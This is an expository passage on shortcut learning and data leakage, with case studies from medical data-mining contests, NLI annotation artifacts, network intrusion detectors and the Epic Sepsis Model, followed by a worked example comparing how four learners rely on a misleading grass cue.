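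Perlich and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict which range a patient's number fell in, using only non-cancerous regions of the images. It identified the lowest range with an AUC of 0.865 and the highest with 0.75. They concluded that any reasonable model could partly infer the source from the images, perhaps from slight differences in machine calibration. Deleting the patient numbers would therefore not have solved the problem, and Perlich and colleagues concluded that every contestant's score was probably inflated.

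This is good evidence that the image features contained the cue, but weaker evidence that the cancer models used it. Some of the harmless regions came from patients who had cancer elsewhere in the breast, and their tissue may differ for medical reasons. The team also tried neural networks but reported no score for them, so we can't tell from the contest whether a network would have relied on the source more or less than the SVM did.

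### The trace of a deleted diagnosis

The same team won a second medical contest in 2008, run by the data-mining section of INFORMS, a society for operations research. Contestants had to identify hospital records of patients who had caught pneumonia during their stay. The diagnosis codes for pneumonia appeared in several of the tables, so the organisers deleted those codes and left the rest of each record unchanged.

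Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009) describe in *Medical Data Mining* how deleting pneumonia and related conditions from patients' records left a cue. A record that had listed only those conditions now listed none, although another field still marked it as a medical record rather than, say, an accounting entry. In the test data, every record with this combination belonged to a patient with pneumonia. The team estimated that this cue alone was enough for an AUC of 0.84. The runner-up scored 0.83 and the winning logistic regression 0.88.

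A contestant could easily have used the trace without knowing it. One of the team's logistic regressions included the number of diagnosis codes in a record and scored 0.80. When the team treated the count as a set of categories instead of a quantity, the score rose to 0.88. A quantity has only one weight, but treating the count as categories gives "no codes" its own weight, so the model can learn that empty records are high-risk while records with one code are not. An additive model could fit the same spike at zero with its shape function, and a reader might notice it in the chart.

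The team's software for combining the four tables also reached 0.88 without the feature they had built to capture the trace. They concluded that the software had probably captured the trace in some other way.

### Where leakage and shortcuts overlap

Data miners call this problem leakage. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich, 2012) defines it as the introduction of information about the target that a modeller should not legitimately have. Whether a feature is legitimate depends on how people will use the model. Rosset and colleagues say that even the patient number could be legitimate if its ranges corresponded to regions where cancer is more common and the model were used across the same regions. It is not legitimate if patients were put in a range because they had cancer, which seems to be what happened.

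For models that predict the future, Rosset and colleagues propose that every feature must have the value it had at the time of the prediction, and the label must be settled later. This rule is hard to follow with databases that people keep updating. At IBM, some of the same researchers added text from companies' websites to help predict which companies would buy IBM products. They had only the current websites, some of which named products such as WebSphere because the company had already bought them. The researchers removed the obvious words by hand and acknowledged that subtler traces might remain.

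Leakage and shortcuts overlap in the two contests, where models could use a feature that was not legitimately available and would fail without it. But some shortcuts involve no leakage in this sense. Asthma and grass both pass the time rule, because a doctor knows at admission whether a patient has asthma, and a camera records the grass along with the cow.

Some leakage involves no shortcut. People often replace missing values with an average, and UCSB Library's *Data leakage* warns against calculating that average from the training and test data together. Doing so lets information about the test data into training and makes the score too optimistic, but the model has not learned to depend on a misleading feature. DataEval's software documentation page *Data Leakage* distinguishes three kinds of problem: poor separation of training and test data, features that are unavailable at prediction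 time, and test sets that don't represent the population of interest. Most shortcuts that come from data collection are of the last two kinds.

Careful separation of training and test data removes the inflated score in the averaging example, but it doesn't help with the patient numbers, because their link with cancer also held in the contest's test data. Rosset and colleagues recommend exploring the data with few preconceptions, distrusting results that look too good, and trying the model early under real conditions. They say the jump from 0.80 to 0.88 after such a small change should have raised suspicion even if nobody had spotted the empty records.

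### Message headers in a classifier of religious texts

The 20 Newsgroups collection contains messages from online discussion groups, and researchers have long used it to test text classifiers. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained an SVM to tell messages about atheism from those about Christianity. It got 94 per cent of the test messages right.

Their SVM used single words as features, but its RBF kernel made it nonlinear. The kernel scores a text by its similarity to training examples, so there is no list of word weights to read. The researchers examined the SVM with LIME, a method they introduced in the same paper. LIME deletes random words from a text, records how the classifier's prediction changes, and fits a small linear model to the results. The words with the largest weights in the linear model mattered most for the prediction.

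For one message, these words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. If the two classes were the same size, a rule that labelled messages containing this word "atheism" and all others "Christianity" would be right about 72 per cent of the time. Removing the headers only partly solved the problem, because the classifier then used the names of people who posted often.

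To estimate the damage, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject and compared the original SVM with one trained after they removed many of the suspect words by hand.

| Accuracy | Newsgroup test messages | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original SVM | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| SVM trained on cleaned text | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Cleaning lowered the score by 5.4 points on the ordinary test and raised it by 11.7 on the web pages, so the worse model scored higher on the ordinary test, as in the experiment by Tanaka and colleagues. The header words and names explain only part of the original model's fall from 94.0 to 57.3 per cent, because the cleaned model also lost almost 20 points. It may have done so because web pages differ from discussion messages in style and content, or because some cues survived the cleaning.

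The same paper describes an experiment in which the researchers added ten artificial features to a data set of product reviews and trained random forests on it. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10 per cent of one class and 20 per cent of the other. In the test data, each was equally common in both classes. The researchers kept training forests until they had pairs whose accuracy differed by no more than 0.1 per cent on the validation data but by at least 5 per cent on the test data. Two forests of the same kind can therefore be about equally accurate on ordinary held-out data and perform quite differently once the cues no longer predict the class. Because the researchers selected these pairs, the experiment does not show how often this happens.

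### Guessing the relation between two sentences from one of them

In natural language inference, a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" class). The core feature is the relation between the sentences, so a program that is given only the hypothesis should do little better than guess.

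Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tested this by giving only the hypotheses to fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word phrases. On SNLI, a widely used collection, it got 67.0 per cent right, compared with 34.3 per cent for always choosing the most common class. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a more varied collection, it got 53.9 and 52.3 per cent right, compared with about 35 per cent for the same baseline.

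The cues came from the people who wrote the hypotheses. For SNLI, crowd workers saw a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each class. To contradict a caption, they often used words such as "nobody" and "never", or said that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. To write a hypothesis that followed from the caption, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". For the neutral class, they tended to add a reason or purpose, which made these hypotheses longer.

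The instructions probably encouraged some of these habits. They gave the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as a hypothesis that follows from it. "Animal" and "outdoors" both turned out to be among the words most strongly associated with that class. Gururangan and colleagues measured the association by pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) × p(class)) ]

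This measure is zero if a word is equally common in every class and positive if it is more common in one class than chance would predict. Even the most informative words were fairly rare, so the classifier's success depended on a combination of many weak cues.

The success of a classifier that sees only the hypothesis shows that the cues exist, but not that a program reading both sentences relies on them. Gururangan and colleagues therefore tested three neural networks that read both sentences. The best network correctly classified 93.4 per cent of the SNLI examples that fastText had got right and 72.7 per cent of those it had got wrong. The networks probably used the cues, although the examples fastText got wrong may also be harder for other reasons. But the best network can't have depended on the cues alone, because it would then have scored far below 72.7 per cent on those examples.

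Gururangan and colleagues note that a logistic regression and a neural network, neither given the premise, produced results similar to fastText's. The simple models could use the cues here about as well as the network could.

The collection problem appeared again in later data. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) reports that fastText scored 62.6 on clinical sentences without being given the premise, against 33.3 for always choosing one class. *IndoNLI* (2021) compares Indonesian test sentences written by lay people and by experts. The best model given only the hypothesis scored about 60 per cent on the lay sentences and up to 14 per cent lower on the expert ones. This suggests that the writing procedure matters, but the models were not trained on expert sentences, so the experts may have had habits that the models could not learn.

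Replacing the crowd workers with language models did not remove the cues either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) tested naive Bayes, which classifies a text by how often each of its words occurs in each class, and BERT, a deep neural network. Both could predict labels from the hypotheses alone when language models had written them. Classifiers trained on one language model's sentences also did better on sentences from other language models than on SNLI, which may mean that language models produce similar cues. On SNLI's own test sentences, naive Bayes scored 0.64 and BERT 0.72.

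Filtering such data after collection is difficult. If someone deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains only in the other two classes and becomes a cue for them. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the cues across the classes, or changing the instructions so that writers use a wider range of strategies.

### Intrusion detectors that recognised the test network

Researchers who build attack detectors rarely have labelled traffic from real networks, because it is private and hard to label, so they often set up a small network, run attacks on it and record the traffic. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) examines published detectors with a program called Trustee, which trains a decision tree to imitate another model. Trustee repeatedly fits trees to samples of the model's predictions, adds examples that the trees got wrong, and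 keeps only the branches that cover the most data. An expert can then check whether the conditions in the tree make sense.

One random forest was trained on CIC-IDS-2017, a public data set with 13 kinds of attack and 78 features for each connection. In one of these attacks, Heartbleed, the attacker sends a server a short message, overstates its length, and receives private data from the server's memory in reply. The forest detected the Heartbleed attacks in the test data perfectly, with an F1 of 1. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks found, and 0 means that the model found none. The test data contained as few as three Heartbleed examples.

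The researchers inspected the recordings and saw that the attacker had never closed the connection between messages, which made the total time between the server's packets unusually long. They then generated 1,000 new attacks with the same tool, this time closing the connection once the server had leaked its data, and the forest missed all of them.

Jacobs and colleagues classify this as a failure on data unlike the training data and do not call it a shortcut. It probably is one by the definition used here, because keeping connections open for a long time was a habit of the people who made the recordings and not an essential part of the attack. The experiment also shows a weakness of Trustee, whose tree reproduced the forest's decisions on the original data without fully capturing what the forest depended on. The tree separated Heartbleed from everything else by the size of the server's largest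 reply, which was similar in the new attacks, so the forest would have caught them if it had followed the same rule.

The tree showed a second likely shortcut. The forest used port numbers to identify attacks on file-transfer and remote-login services, but a port number shows only which service a connection is meant for, and legitimate users of those services connect to the same ports.

A second detector, nPrintML, used automated model selection and 4,480 features, most of them single bits from packet headers. It reached an F1 of 0.999 on data from CIC-IDS-2017. Trustee showed that it relied on the packets' time-to-live field, a counter that each router lowers by one. The attacks had come from outside the test network and the harmless traffic from inside, and the attacking machines ran operating systems with different starting values, so the counter indicated where a packet came from. Removing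 this field didn't help much. The retrained detector still scored 0.990 after the researchers had removed one prominent feature after another, leaving only the bits of one optional header field.

They then tried the original detector on traffic from a university campus, where its average F1 was 0.282. It found none of the 1,344 denial-of-service attempts, in which an attacker tries to overwhelm a server. The labels came from another detection program and may contain errors. Campus traffic also differs from the test network in many ways besides this counter, so the shortcut may not explain the whole drop.

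Jacobs and colleagues also found this problem in a deep network, a convolutional network that seemed to recognise encrypted VPN traffic almost perfectly. The recordings of ordinary traffic contained a header that about 90 per cent of the VPN recordings lacked, so the same byte position held different information in the two classes. A well-known image classifier similarly used a copyright tag to recognise horses. A decision tree with three conditions on header bytes matched all the convolutional network's test decisions. However, altering those three bytes did not reduce the network's F1 of 0.955, because it could use other header bytes. When the researchers altered the first 128 bytes, its F1 fell to 0.398.

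Jacobs and colleagues could examine only the few detectors whose code and data were public, and they call their cases "in no way representative" of the field. The random forest and the convolutional network also had different tasks and data, so comparing them is not a fair test of the two kinds of learner. In a later editorial that was not peer reviewed, *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues go further and say that AI is causing a credibility crisis in networking research.

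*In Search of netUnicorn* (Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) treats the problem as one of data collection. Beltiukov and colleagues propose training a model, extracting a tree from it, asking an expert to look for suspicious conditions in the tree, and then recording new traffic in which those conditions no longer predict the label. This cycle can repeat several times. They prefer recording new traffic to altering old recordings because network protocols constrain realistic traffic, and random alterations can produce packets that make no sense. The procedure removes only the cues that someone has identified, and they do not claim that it guarantees a model will work on another network.

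## A deployed sepsis model that drew on clinicians' own suspicions

Most of the models described so far were used only in research projects or contests, but the Epic Sepsis Model has scored patients in hundreds of US hospitals. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, built it to warn staff about patients who may be developing sepsis. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but doctors miss cases because the first symptoms are vague.

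### How Epic built the first version

The first version is a logistic regression with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Epic developed it on records from three unnamed health care organisations, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). The records covered 405,000 patient encounters, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes during their stay. Epic suggests that hospitals set the alert threshold between 5 and 8.

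Antibiotics are among the model's inputs. Doctors give antibiotics to patients they think have an infection, so this input partly records what a doctor already believes.

Clinicians' decisions also shaped the label. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, a University of Michigan researcher who helped evaluate the model, describes this in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. He told Stat News that "it's essentially trying to predict what physicians are already doing" (Tech Brew, 2021). Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model.

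### Accuracy before and after doctors act

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. They replaced Epic's label with one based on clinical criteria and obtained an AUC of 0.63. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 18 per cent of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis.

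The model caught 843 cases, and in 183 of them the patient had not received antibiotics on time. In the other 660, doctors were already treating the patient promptly. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged hospital stays to find one patient whose treatment was late.

Kamran and colleagues examined the timing more closely in 77,582 stays at the same health system between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them, or 4.9 per cent. They picked four orders that suggest a doctor suspects sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (which tests for bacteria in the blood) and a lactate measurement (which can reveal that organs are short of oxygen). In 85 per cent of the sepsis stays, a doctor placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

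For each stay, they took the highest score the model gave during a permitted period and calculated the AUC from those scores. Then they shortened the period.

| Scores included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 |
| Before an order for fluids | 0.61 |
| Before any treatment order (antibiotics or fluids) | 0.55 |
| Before an order for a blood culture | 0.53 |
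| Before any diagnostic order (blood culture or lactate) | 0.49 |
| Before the sepsis criteria and all four kinds of order | 0.47 |

The model's AUC of 0.87 is a different measure from the share of sepsis patients it flagged, although Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* can give the impression that it identified 87 per cent of them. With the alert threshold at 6 and all scores included, the model flagged 79 per cent of sepsis patients. When only scores from before the criteria were met and the orders placed counted, it flagged 20 per cent. Of the stays it flagged in that period, 5 per cent involved sepsis, about the same as in the whole hospital, so an alert at that stage did not help doctors predict who would develop sepsis.

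### How much of the fall comes from the orders

The fall from 0.87 to 0.62 is weak evidence of a shortcut. Patients' blood pressure, temperature and test results get worse once they have sepsis, so any reasonable model should detect sepsis more accurately at that point, even without a shortcut.

The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 is more informative, but it also has several possible causes. One is that the model has less data early in a stay. The median record contained 79 laboratory and medication orders when the patient met the sepsis criteria and 22 when the first suspicious order appeared. Kamran and colleagues divided the sepsis stays into five groups by the amount of data available. The model did worse before the first suspicious order in every group, though by less in the groups with more data.

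They also trained a simpler logistic regression that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09 over the same two periods, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. More than half of the fall in Epic's AUC could therefore have happened without reliance on orders. The remaining 0.06 is a rough estimate of what Epic's model gained from them. It could be too low, because a nursing score may also reflect a nurse's suspicion.

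The use of maximum scores may explain why the AUC fell below 0.5. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, while the median stay for other patients was 86 hours. If the maximum for those other patients came from the whole stay, it was typically the highest of about 258 scores, compared with about 15 for a sepsis patient. The highest of 258 scores tends to be larger than the highest of 15, even if both patients are equally ill. This affects both models, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either AUC.

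### Why an order predicts so well

A doctor's order can have a large weight in a model and still be of no use to the doctor. Suppose, as an invented example, that doctors order a blood culture for 70 per cent of the patients who turn out to have sepsis and for 10 per cent of the others. A logistic regression with this one feature gives it a weight of 3.04, which multiplies the odds of sepsis by 21. The model has an AUC of 0.80 after the doctors place their orders. Before they do, the feature is zero for every patient, so all patients get the same score and the AUC is 0.50.

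The weight of 3.04 is optimal for records that include the orders. The link between orders and sepsis is real and would hold at any hospital where doctors are good at recognising sepsis. The model fails because its users need the prediction before doctors place the orders. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage, and it resembles the traces that revealed the answers in the medical contests. In the pneumonia records, by contrast, the doctors' treatment changed the outcome.

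Doctors' decisions leave a signal in many kinds of medical record. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and tried to predict who would be alive about three years later. They first used logistic regression with only a patient's age, sex and race and whether the record contained a particular laboratory test. For 233 of 272 tests, the presence of the test was linked to survival. Most were linked to lower survival, but 22 were linked to higher survival, including cholesterol tests, which doctors typically order at routine check-ups.

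Next they used additive models to compare a test's result with its timing (the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test of the same kind). The result, the timing or both improved the predictions for 174 tests. For 118 of these, the timing was the better predictor.

The timing of a white blood cell test can suggest that a doctor was worried about the patient. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, and 85.4 per cent of patients with a normal count at 4 a.m. survived. Survival was higher among patients with an abnormal count at 4 p.m., at 93.0 per cent for low counts and 91.4 per cent for high ones. Among patients with a normal count less than a day after another test, only 78.9 per cent survived.

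Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models simple, with one kind of test in each. A model that also included a patient's diagnoses and medication might gain much less from the timing of tests. Some blood values also change naturally over the day, so the hour of a test may carry biological information too. But the study shows that logistic regression and additive models can extract doctors' judgements from records that don't state them.

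Whether this signal is a cue depends on who uses it. Agniel and colleagues suggest that insurers could use it to predict life expectancy or costs, and an insurer has no reason to object if the information comes from a doctor's worry. But a doctor who wants an early warning of sepsis has reason to object, because the signal repeats the doctor's own opinion.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In Jercich's report, the company argues that an alert threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It also argues that hospitals must tune the model before using it, and that the 183 patients who got antibiotics late are the kind the model is meant to find. MedCity News (2021) adds that Epic cited a preprint from University of Colorado Health, where the model was more accurate than the hospital's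 existing early warning score.

The argument about thresholds applies to the missed cases and false alarms, but not to the AUC of 0.63, which does not depend on the threshold.

A higher threshold could also delay the alerts. In a study reported by EHRIntelligence, the model was more specific at thresholds of 8 to 10 but missed more cases. Clinicians had typically acted on a suspected infection 68 to 145 minutes before a score crossed those thresholds.

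The 183 patients are a better argument for the model. Even if it mostly repeats doctors' suspicions, a model could still help if it reached some patients whom busy staff had overlooked and the staff could cope with the other alerts. Researchers have to compare patients' care with and without the alerts to find out whether this happens.

### Studies of patients' care

Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes such a comparison at one emergency department in Cleveland. From August to December 2019, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues randomly assigned patients to care with or without visible alerts. The final analysis included 598 patients.

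| Median | Alerts visible (285) | Alerts silenced (313) |
|---|---|---|
| Hours from arrival to antibiotics | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Days alive and out of hospital, of 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 |

Tarabichi said that a validation study measures how well the model performs, whereas his trial tested whether doctors do better with it. The two results are compatible. At Michigan, a lactate measurement was the first order suggesting that clinicians suspected sepsis in 47 per cent of the sepsis stays. An alert that comes after a doctor orders the measurement but before anyone gives antibiotics predicts nothing new, but it may still save time.

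The trial therefore supports using the alerts in that department, but it doesn't show that the model recognised sepsis before the doctors did. A much simpler reminder, sent whenever someone orders a lactate measurement, might have worked as well, but the trial didn't test one. The benefit also hasn't appeared everywhere. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which the model didn't shorten the time to antibiotics.

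*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a 2026 preprint, covers 101,138 encounters in one health system before and after clinicians could see Epic's scores. The researchers trained models on the earlier period to estimate what would have happened later without the scores. Observed mortality was 1.21 per cent, against an expected 1.82 per cent. Antibiotic use was 43.52 per cent, against an expected 47.04 per cent, which is evidence against the worry that frequent alerts lead to overtreatment.

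The alerts probably don't explain the whole fall in mortality. Deaths were a third lower than expected, and Kamran and colleagues attribute about a third of US hospital deaths to sepsis, so the alerts would have had to prevent nearly every sepsis death. The later period ran only from late August to late December 2024, while the earlier one covered more than a year, including a whole winter. Without random assignment, the researchers can't rule out that the later patients were less ill in ways the records did not capture.

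### The revised model

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses boosted trees instead of logistic regression. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, report that this version has 66 features and that Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 clinical definition of sepsis. Hospitals can refit it to their own patients.

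In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested refitted versions of the model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. They counted the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a body fluid culture as the moment clinicians recognised sepsis.

| AUC of the second version | Before sepsis criteria | Before clinicians recognised sepsis |
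|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The AUC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site, far less than the 0.15 that Kamran and colleagues measured for the first version. The second version's correct predictions of sepsis typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the clinicians' first order, depending on the site. This version seems to depend much less on what clinicians have already done.

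The improvement can't be credited to the trees, because Epic changed the learner and the label together. Wong and colleagues write that the revision also addressed earlier concerns about the method. They list the use of antibiotics as a predictor and non-clinical labels among the first version's likely faults. Either fault could have affected a tree model as easily as a logistic regression. The improvement is consistent with the data having caused the problem, but confirming that would require a comparison that changed one thing at a time.

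The new label still depends on doctors. Under Sepsis-3, as the researchers applied it, a patient has a suspected infection only if someone orders a culture and gives antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed is therefore labeled as not having it, and a correct alarm for that patient counts as a false positive. As a result, the study can't show how well the model finds cases that doctors miss.

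The alerts were also live during the study, so an alert could have prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders would have helped the prediction count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this but note that sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived. Tuttle and colleagues avoided the problem by studying 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston while the model ran silently. Their AUC was 0.86, so live alerts are unlikely to explain the good results elsewhere.

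The figure of 0.86 uses one maximum score per patient, taken from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and from the whole stay for everyone else. Half of those other patients left within 4.7 hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm. The researchers also checked every hour whether a recent high score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. In that analysis, the average AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues obtained AUCs between 0.75 and 0.86 in a similar analysis with a four-hour window, perhaps because their sites, unlike the Boston hospitals, had refitted the model.

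The first version is still in use. Epic told Wong and colleagues that, as of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still had it, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version.

### What researchers can establish without the coefficients

Researchers need only scores, diagnoses and the times of orders to find out whether a model ranks patients usefully before anyone acts. The first version did not do so at Michigan, but it may elsewhere. At the four sites in the 2026 study, its AUC before patients met the sepsis criteria ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that it also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

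The same data can't show which inputs were responsible, though Kamran and colleagues suspect the antibiotics. Doctors order blood cultures when patients look ill, so the orders and the patients' vital signs often change together. A model that used only vital signs could therefore improve at about the same time.

A logistic regression model is easy to read only if you have its weights. A researcher who had them could recalculate each score with the antibiotics and other clinician-driven inputs set to zero. If the ranking of patients after the first order became much worse, the model had depended on those inputs; if it hardly changed, the model had relied mostly on vital signs and test results. Epic says that administrators at its customers' hospitals can see the full formula and inputs, so a hospital could run this test on its own records.

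Even someone with the model's weights could not tell whether it relied on clinicians' actions more than was optimal. Epic used those actions to date sepsis in its label, so the most accurate possible rule for predicting that label might also give them a large weight. Measuring any excess reliance would require the original training data from the three unnamed organisations.

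## A worked example: four learners given the same misleading cue

With invented data, unlike Epic's records, you can calculate exactly how much a model should rely on the misleading cue, then check whether logistic regression, a decision tree, a rule list and an additive model rely on it more than that.

This example again uses photographs of cows and other animals, but the photographer stood further away, so the outline is harder to make out. It points to the right label in 85 per cent of photographs. The grass does so in 95 per cent, because these farms keep nearly all their cows on pasture and their other animals in bare yards. Half of the photographs show cows. The outline and the grass mislead independently of each other, both among photographs of cows and among photographs of other animals. In 800 photographs with exactly these proportions, the counts are as follows.

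| Cow's outline | Grass | Cows | Other animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 323 | 3 |
| yes | no | 17 | 57 |
| no | yes | 57 | 17 |
| no | no | 3 | 323 |

### What each model learns

If "yes" counts as +1 and "no" as −1, logistic regression gives

log-odds of a cow = 1.73 × outline + 2.94 × grass.

The weights are ln(0.85/0.15) for the outline and ln(0.95/0.05) for the grass. (Coding the features as 1 and 0, as in the earlier example, would double them and add a constant.) *Complexity Matters* (2024) derives the same formula, ln(λ/(1−λ)), for a model whose only input is a cue that agrees with the label with probability λ. The grass therefore gets a weight of 2.94 with or without the outline in the data, because the two features fail independently.

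The predicted probability of a cow is 99 per cent when both features are present, 77 per cent for grass alone, 23 per cent for the outline alone and 1 per cent for neither. When only one feature is present, the model predicts a cow if that feature is grass and no cow if it is the outline, because the weight on grass (2.94) is larger than the weight on the outline (1.73).

The decision tree splits on the grass first because that reduces the entropy by 0.71 bits, while splitting on the outline would reduce it by only 0.39. Inside each branch, splitting on the outline gains another 0.08 bits. The four leaves then hold the same percentages of cows as above. Both leaves on the grass side still predict "cow" and both on the other side still predict "not a cow", so the second split changes the probabilities but no decisions.

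Angelino and colleagues score a rule list by its error rate plus a penalty λ for each rule (a different λ from the one above). With a penalty of 0.01, "if grass, then cow; otherwise not" scores 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06, and the same list with the outline in place of grass scores 0.16. An extra rule about the outline corrects no errors, so the best list contains only the grass rule.

The additive model learns ±1.73 for the outline and ±2.94 for the grass, the same values as the logistic regression. Including a function of both features together would contribute nothing, because independent evidence adds on the log-odds scale.

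All four models therefore make the same yes-or-no decisions, which are the best available for these data. Each model has a bias of zero, as Hermann and colleagues define it, because its decisions rely on the cue exactly as much as the optimal classifier's do.

### The same models on other farms

Now suppose people use the models on other farms. On some, all the animals spend half their time on grass, so grass does not help identify the species. On others, the cows stand in yards and the other animals graze, and using grass as the cue gives the wrong label 95 per cent of the time. The outline is as reliable as before.

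| Share of photographs classified correctly | Farms like the training data | Grass uninformative | Grass reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the four models | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Outline alone | 85% | 85% | 85% |

This is hard to detect from the predicted probabilities. In 14 per cent of the photographs from the reversed farms, the outline is also misleading, and the logistic regression assigns the wrong label a probability of 99 per cent. In another 81 per cent, the outline is right, but the model still assigns the wrong label a probability of 77 per cent.

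Keeping the outline in the model does help with ranking. Where the grass is uninformative, the logistic regression, the additive model and the two-level tree have an AUC of 0.68, while the one-rule list has 0.50. A user who ranked photographs by score, or moved the threshold after noticing a problem, would benefit from the outline information, which the one-rule list omits.

### Three core features, and the cost of a short model

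The example so far is unkind to the longer models, because a single core feature can never outweigh the grass. Suppose the data also record whether the animal has a cow's head and a cow's coat. Each of these points to the right label 85 per cent of the time, and all four features fail independently. The logistic regression becomes

log-odds of a cow = 1.73 × (outline + head + coat) + 2.94 × grass.

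If all three body features contradict the grass, they contribute 5.20 and outweigh it. If they split two to one, they contribute only 1.73 and the grass decides. The model therefore follows the grass unless all three body features contradict it. They are all right in 0.85³ = 61.4 per cent of photographs and all wrong in 0.15³ = 0.3 per cent, so if the grass is right with probability q,

accuracy = 0.997 × q + 0.614 × (1 − q).

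The next table gives the result for q = 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05, along with the best models that use fewer features.

| Features in the model | Farms like the training data | Grass uninformative | Grass reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 95.0% | 50.0% | 5.0% |
| Grass and one body feature | 95.0% | 50.0% | 5.0% |
| Grass and two body features | 96.5% | 85.0% | 73.5% |
| Grass and three body features | 97.8% | 80.5% | 63.3% |
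| Three body features, no grass | 93.9% | 93.9% | 93.9% |

The full model is less than three points better than the one-rule list on the familiar farms, but 58 points better on the reversed ones. A short rule list is easy to read, but its predictions can depend entirely on one cue. A list with room for only one feature uses the one that predicts best in training, which here is the grass.

Adding body features does not always reduce a model's dependence on the grass, though. The model with two body features performs better on the unfamiliar farms than the model with three. In the smaller model, two body features that agree contribute 3.47, enough to outweigh the grass, and both are right in 72 per cent of photographs. In the larger model, all three must agree to outweigh the grass, and all three are right less often.

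The length of the rule list depends on the penalty. If a rule can combine three conditions, three rules can reproduce the full model's decisions: if all three body features are present, cow; if none is, not a cow; if grass, cow; otherwise not. This list is wrong in 2.25 per cent of the training photographs. With λ = 0.01, its score is 0.0525, which is better than the one-rule list's 0.06. With λ = 0.015, its score is 0.0675, which is worse than the one-rule list's 0.065. A modeller who raises λ from 0.01 to 0.015 for readability therefore gets a list that is right 5 per cent of the time on the reversed farms instead of 63 per cent, while training accuracy falls by less than three points. If each rule can test only one feature, the one-rule list is already the best at λ = 0.01.

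Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove that short models have a related weakness. If each rule in a rule list tests one feature, an adversary who flips a single yes-or-no feature in each example can do serious damage. In the cow example, this adversary makes the one-rule list wrong on every photograph, while the full model still gets 58 per cent right. A cue that changes on another farm is a milder threat, because nobody picks the worst feature for each photograph. But a short model is exposed to both threats because it relies on few features.

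Hsu and colleagues suggest keeping a Rashomon set, a collection of different models that are almost as accurate as the best one, and switching to another when the model in use fails. Here, a model that uses the three body features without the grass would be a good replacement, but someone would first have to notice the failure. A search with the 1 to 3 per cent tolerance that Hsu and colleagues describe as typical would also miss this model, because it is 3.8 points less accurate than the full model in training.

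A model with few features can still use the right ones. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) reports such a case with neural networks that select a small set of inputs, trained on coloured images of digits. Selecting inputs by training loss may keep those that carry the misleading colour. Selection that also required predictions to stay stable under small adversarial changes gave better accuracy after the colours shifted, with almost the same sparsity (0.969 against 0.966). A short model can therefore depend heavily on a misleading cue, but it does so because the selection criterion favours that cue.

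### A weaker cue

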